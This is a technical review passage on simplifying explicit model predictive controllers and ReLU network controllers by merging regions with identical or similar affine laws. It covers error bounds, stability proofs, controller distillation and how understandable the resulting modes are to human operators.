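A model predictive controller plans several commands ahead at every step and applies only the first. Explicit model predictive control plans in advance for every state and stores the result as a table of polyhedra, each with its own affine law. The number of polyhedra grows exponentially with the number of steps in the plan, which *Explicit MPC for the constrained zonotope case* (2025) calls the main challenge of the method.

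Many entries in such a table give the same first command. König and Mönnigmann (2020), in *Accelerating MPC by online detection of state space sets*, explain why. Each polyhedron has one law for the whole plan, and two of these laws can give the same first command but differ later. This happens when the limits on the first step are enough to determine the first command. For example, if the plan starts at full throttle, the first command is the same whatever comes next. A limit on the next state can have the same effect. Suppose the cart samples ten times a second and has a speed limit of 4 metres per second. Wherever the plan reaches that limit at the next sample, v + 0.1u = 4, so the law for the first command is u = 10(4 − v) however the plan continues.

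König and Mönnigmann wanted to avoid solving an optimisation problem at every step. Simulations had shown that the state often enters a new polyhedron at each step, much as HalfCheetah's state enters a new region. They could skip 10 to 40 percent of the optimisation problems in their examples by checking whether the law for the first command still applied.

Geyer, Torrisi and Morari (2004), in *Optimal Complexity Reduction of Piecewise Affine Models based on Hyperplane Arrangements*, look for the smallest table that gives exactly the same commands. They extend every face of every polyhedron into a hyperplane, which cuts the space into cells. They label each cell with a string of plus and minus signs that shows which side of each hyperplane it lies on. The union of two cells is convex exactly when their strings differ in one sign.

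For example, the cart's network with a useless third unit has boundaries at s = −1, s = 0 and s = 1. The two halves of its "ease" region have the strings + − − and + + −. These strings differ only in the middle sign, and both halves have the same law, so the program joins the halves.

For larger groups, the program finds the smallest polyhedron, bounded by the existing hyperplanes, that contains all the connected cells sharing a law. If no other law occurs inside it, that polyhedron becomes one merged region. Otherwise the program cuts it along a hyperplane and repeats this on both sides. It tries the hyperplanes in turn and keeps the cuts that leave the fewest pieces.

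In their example, a controller with two state variables had 252 polyhedra but only 19 different laws. Merging reduced the polyhedra to 39. It couldn't reach 19 because the merged pieces must be convex and must not overlap, and the areas that share a law often aren't convex. An operator doesn't need convex pieces, so the number of linear regions, which is between 19 and 39, is the more relevant count.

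The calculation took 4.5 minutes on a desktop computer of the time, because extending the faces of the 252 polyhedra produced 5,200 cells. Geyer and colleagues say this restricts the method to controllers with few polyhedra and few state variables. When some boundaries exist only inside a cell made by earlier ones, as in a deep network, their program can merge polyhedra within each of those cells separately. This is faster but misses merges across the edge between two cells.

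Other methods target the regions where a command is at its limit. *Separating Functions for Complexity Reduction of Explicit Model Predictive Control* (Rauová, Kvasnica and Fikar) deletes many of these regions from the table and uses a single function to determine which limit applies. *Polygonic Representation of Explicit Model Predictive Control* (Oravec, Blažek and colleagues, 2013) allows merged regions to be non-convex and stores only their outlines. This saves memory, but the controller takes longer to find which region the state is in.

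### Why trained networks have few exact matches

When the state crosses a unit's boundary, K changes by a column times a row. The row holds the slopes of the unit's input, and the column holds the strength of the unit's effect on each command. K stays the same only if the column is zero. This normally happens only when units that are off block every path from the unit to the commands, because otherwise the column is a sum of products of weights, which training almost never makes exactly zero.

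Exact matches therefore occur mainly where later units are off. *SkelEx and BoundEx* (2023) describes a program that uses this fact as it draws a network's regions layer by layer. Each ReLU makes everything below zero flat, and the program then joins neighbouring regions that have the same slope. It doesn't need to compare the constants, since the laws of neighbouring regions agree on their shared boundary. Without this merging, the program would have to carry every activation region into the next layer, which would take far more computation.

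Exact merging shortens García Soto and Prabhakar's list of eight pieces to six, one of which is only a ray with no area.

Model predictive controllers have more exact matches between regions because their outputs reach the limits exactly. A network trained to imitate one may output 0.998 in one region and 1.001 in the next where the original outputs 1 in both. Adding the two clipping layers that Karg and Lucia describe restores exact matches wherever the unclipped command is beyond the limit, but not where it falls slightly short.

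Regions with nearly the same affine function seem to be much more common than exact matches. *Optimization with Region-Reduced ReLU Neural Networks* (Plate, Ganzer and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2022 study by Gamba and colleagues, who found that many regions of trained networks have affine functions similar to those of nearby regions.

### Merging regions with similar laws

Suppose an engineer puts several regions into one group and describes them all with a single law, u = K̂x + k̂. In region i the true command differs from this by

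e(x) = (K_i − K̂)x + (k_i − k̂)

This difference is affine, so over a bounded polyhedron each of its entries is largest at a corner, and a linear program can find the maximum. Let ε be the largest difference over the whole group. Then the loop always satisfies

x(t+1) = Ax(t) + B(K̂x(t) + k̂) + Be(t), where each entry of e(t) is at most ε in size

An engineer can treat e as an unknown disturbance within this bound, as Abate and colleagues do with the error of a network that imitates a plant. A safety proof for the merged model with this disturbance then also covers the original loop. If the plant is also subject to disturbances such as wind, the bound must cover both these and e.

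García Soto and Prabhakar's controller is small enough to do this by hand. Its constants are all zero, so we only need to compare the gains, which are the entries of K. The five wedges are arranged in a circle around the origin. The largest difference in any gain between neighbours is as follows.

| Neighbouring regions | Largest difference in a gain |
|---|---|
| Lower right and upper right | 0.952 |
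| Upper right and top | 0.350 |
| Top and left | 0.602 |
| Left and bottom | 0.602 |
| Bottom and lower right | 0.602 |

With a tolerance of 0.4, only the upper-right and top regions merge, which leaves four modes. Averaging the two regions' gains gives the commands u1 = 0 and u2 = 0.777x1 + 0.427x2. The original controller's u2 is larger by 0.175|x1 − x2|, which is at most 0.175V, where V = |x1| + |x2| is the Lyapunov function used to prove the original loop stable.

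The merged law alone would reduce V to at most 0.803V in one step. An error in the second command moves x1 by 0.32 times the error's size and x2 by 0.5 times, so it adds at most 0.82 × 0.175V = 0.144V. Together these bounds give at most 0.947V after each step, which also proves that the original loop is stable. A trajectory that starts inside the diamond V ≤ 100 stays there, so it cannot reach any unsafe states outside it.

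With a tolerance of 0.65, the bottom and lower-right regions can also merge, leaving three modes. The averaged law is u1 = 0.427x1 − 0.777x2 and u2 = 0.651x1 − 0.049x2, with errors of up to 0.175V in u1 and 0.301V in u2. An error in the first command adds at most 0.86 times its size to V, so V falls to at most (0.490 + 0.151 + 0.247)V, or about 0.89V.

If the tolerance is 1, all five regions merge. Taking the midpoint of each gain's range gives a single control law with errors of up to 0.476 V.

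| Tolerance | Modes | Largest error in a command | Guaranteed V after one step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 0 | 0.88V |
| 0.4 | 4 | 0.175V | 0.95V |
| 0.65 | 3 | 0.301V | 0.95V |
| 1 | 1 | 0.476V | 1.25V (no proof) |

The last row is a false alarm, because the original loop is stable. The merged model allows the error to increase V at every step, which never happens with the real controller.

A merged law can be more accurate than the average of the regions' laws. For the upper-right and top regions, the law u2 = 0.76x1 + 0.602x2 has errors of at most 0.079V, less than half those of the averaged law. This improves the merged mode's guarantee to 0.84V. Because that is better than the left region's 0.88V, the merge doesn't weaken the stability proof.

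Merging also shortens the sequence of modes that an operator would see. Without merging, the trajectory from (100, 0) passes through the lower-right, upper-right and top regions. With a tolerance of 0.4, it enters the merged mode after the first step and stays there.

The merged laws no longer agree at the boundaries. At (−50, 50), on the edge between the left and top regions, the true commands are zero. The averaged law gives a second command of −17.5 on one side of that edge, and the left region's law gives 0 on the other. The mismatch is harmless if the merged laws only describe the controller for a proof or a display and the original network still runs the plant. If the engineer replaces the network with the merged laws, the command jumps at that edge.

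A tolerance also doesn't determine a unique grouping. At 0.65, the bottom region could merge with either the left or the lower-right region, giving three modes either way. A program that compares only neighbours can merge all five regions into one mode, since four of the five neighbouring pairs differ by 0.602 or less. The left and upper-right regions would share that mode although their gains differ by 0.952. Requiring every pair in a group to be within the tolerance prevents this.

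Engineers already have tools for approximately merging the regions of explicit controllers. MathWorks provides a Matlab function that merges regions if their gains are identical and their union is convex, with a user-set tolerance for deciding which regions qualify. The same function can delete every region too small to contain a ball of a chosen radius. Christophersen, Zeilinger and colleagues (2007) also remove regions, but their algorithm guarantees that the loop remains stable, that an allowed control input always exists, and that the loss of performance is bounded.

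### Replacing a large controller with a small one

An engineer could also avoid listing the large controller's regions by training a new, smaller network to imitate it and then measuring how far apart the two can be. Fabiani and Goulart (2022), in *Robust stabilization of polytopic systems via fast and reliable neural network-based approximations*, worked out when such a replacement is safe for linear plants whose matrices can vary within known limits. They start from a traditional controller that is known to stabilise the plant but takes too much memory or computation to run. They then encode the ReLU network and the traditional controller in one mixed-integer program, whose solution gives the exact worst-case error between them.

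The effect of that error is easy to see in the five-region loop. Suppose a smaller network's commands are always within 0.01 of the original ones. An error of 0.01 in both commands adds at most 1.68 × 0.01 to V, so

next V ≤ 0.88V + 0.0168

From any starting state, V falls towards 0.14 or lower, since 0.0168/0.12 = 0.14. The bound shows that the loop ends up in a small diamond around the origin, but not that it settles exactly there. Fabiani and Goulart's guarantee for their more general plants has the same form, and the size of the final set depends on the worst-case error.

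Karg and Lucia remove this remaining uncertainty by adjusting a trained network so that, near the resting point, it follows the linear-quadratic regulator, the best linear law for a linear plant when no limit is active. The loop can then settle exactly at the resting point, and the region most important to the operator follows a law that an engineer chose.

*AReN* (Ferlez and Shoukry, 2019) proves that a ReLU network can reproduce a model predictive controller exactly if the network is sized correctly for the number of affine pieces in the control law. The proof uses a formula that combines the pieces through maxima and minima. For the cart, the formula is u = max(−1, min(s, 1)), which contains all three laws and no explicit boundaries. The algorithm computes an upper bound on the number of pieces without building the table, so the network may be larger than necessary. Training also isn't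 guaranteed to find the right weights.

The smaller controller doesn't have to be a neural network. *Explainable RL Policies by Distilling to Locally-Specialized Linear Policies* (Deproost, Steckelmacher and Nowé, 2025) replaces a trained network with a set of linear laws, each attached to a reference point in the state space. Every state uses the law of the nearest reference point. The algorithm starts with one law and compares it with the original controller as the controller runs. Where the match is poor, it adds a new reference point with its own law. From time to time it compares pairs of neighbouring laws and deletes one of a pair if no parameter differs by more than a threshold.

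They tested this on two small control tasks, one in which an agent crosses a square to reach a corner while avoiding a pit in the middle, and one in which a car must climb a hill. They repeated the procedure 85 times for the first task and 40 times for the second, and ran each resulting controller 1,000 times from random starting states. The simplified controllers matched the original's scores or did slightly better.

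Their results are encouraging, but a good average score doesn't bound the error. The algorithm learns only from states that the original controller visited, so the laws could be badly wrong elsewhere. For an aircraft or a process plant, an engineer would also want a worst-case check like Fabiani and Goulart's. The regions are also hard to describe to a person, because the edge of each one depends on the positions of all the neighbouring reference points. Deproost and colleagues acknowledge that a better explanation would describe each region independently of the others.

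### Training for fewer regions

Much of the work on networks with fewer regions comes from people who put trained networks into optimisation problems, where each unit that can switch needs a binary variable. Plate and colleagues report that penalising large weights during training can make more units stable. A stable unit stays on or off for all relevant inputs, so it creates no region boundary in the domain. Other researchers add a training term that directly rewards stable units. In some settings, dropout, which switches off random units during training, makes the later optimisation harder.

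Plate and colleagues reduce the number of regions after training. They run a sample of inputs through the network and find units that are almost always off. They shift the constants of these units so that they never switch on, then delete them. Next, they merge units that switch on and off for nearly the same inputs. Finally, they shift the constants of units that are almost always on, so that these never switch off and each computes an affine function.

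Deleting a unit can be a very effective way to merge regions, because it removes the unit's boundary everywhere at once. Deleting the cart's tiny extra unit, 0.001 × max(0, d − 6), returns the network from six regions to three, whereas merging region by region would require finding three separate pairs.

In Plate and colleagues' main test, on the design of a chemical plant, their method cut solver time by 40 to 50 percent and gave solutions within 1 percent of the reference. The test did not include a feedback loop. A controller simplified this way would still need an error bound, because a unit that is almost always off in the sample may switch on in a rare but important state.

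Another option is to build a small number of laws into the controller from the start, as Wabartha's HyperCombinator does. *Continuous Action Reinforcement Learning from a Mixture of Interpretable Experts* (2020) goes further and learns a set of state clusters with a single action for each, so that a person can read the whole controller. Every K is then zero. The paper notes that the restrictions needed to keep the controller readable make it difficult to train. *SMOSE* (2024) trains a sparse mixture of small expert controllers. For an arm with two joints that has to touch a target, one of the resulting laws is

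τ1 ≈ 5.2x_T + 3.1y_T, τ2 ≈ 2.5x_T − 2.4Δx + 3.8Δy

where τ1 and τ2 are the joint torques, (x_T, y_T) is the target's position, and Δx and Δy are the distances from the target to the fingertip. An engineer can read this law much more easily than a 64-unit activation pattern.

Cohan and colleagues' imitation-trained HalfCheetah networks suggest that training can reduce mode changes without hurting performance, though not by enough for an operator to keep up with them. None of the merging methods above has been shown to work on a controller of that size, so nobody knows how many modes would remain at a given tolerance.

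### What a tolerance can't settle

Similar gains don't guarantee similar behaviour. The cart's "accelerate" and "brake" regions both have K = 0 and differ only in k, so a program that compared only the gains would put full throttle and full braking into one mode. Comparing k as well solves this case, but not every case. Suppose a plant follows x(t+1) = x(t) + u(t). Under the law u = −0.01x the state shrinks by 1 percent per step, and under u = 0.01x it grows by 1 percent per step until it leaves the safe range. The gains differ by only 0.02, but an operator would want to know which law is active. A stability proof on the merged model would correctly fail here, but a display of only the merged mode would hide the difference.

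The gains also depend on the units of measurement. In "ease", the cart's gain on distance is 1 if distance is in metres and 0.01 if it is in centimetres, so a tolerance on gains could give different modes for the same cart. Comparing the commands over each region avoids this problem, as long as the commands have comparable units.

Regions with similar laws may also lie far apart. In García Soto and Prabhakar's controller, each gain in the upper-right region is within 0.602 of the corresponding gain in the bottom region, so a program with a tolerance of 0.65 can group them, even though the two wedges touch only at the origin. König and Mönnigmann likewise warn that the set of states sharing a first command may be neither convex nor connected. Such a mode might still make sense to an operator if it has a clear meaning, such as "full throttle", but similar gains alone don't give it one.

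The tolerances in this work come from memory limits, solver times and stability proofs, none of which reflects what an operator can perceive. At (100, 0), the three-mode version of the five-region controller gives the commands (42.7, 65.1), while the real controller gives (25.2, 95.2). The stability proof still holds with that difference, but an operator watching the gauges would see it at once. Conversely, a difference of 0.006 in the cart's acceleration could affect a tight proof but be impossible to feel. To set a tolerance for operators, researchers would have to measure how much the controller's response can change before operators notice the change or mispredict the plant's motion.

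No study seems to have tried this, or to have given merged regions to operators as modes. Deproost and colleagues call their laws explainable but evaluate them by the controllers' scores. *SMOSE* interprets the laws themselves, but this takes some work even for researchers. In another of the arm's laws, the second torque is about −6.2x_T + 5.4y_T + 5.2Δy. Because Δy is the fingertip's height minus the target's, the target's height almost cancels out, and the torque depends mainly on x_T and the fingertip's height. This is not obvious from the law as written, where the last two terms appear to have opposite effects, one moving the joint with the target and the other moving the fingertip away from it.
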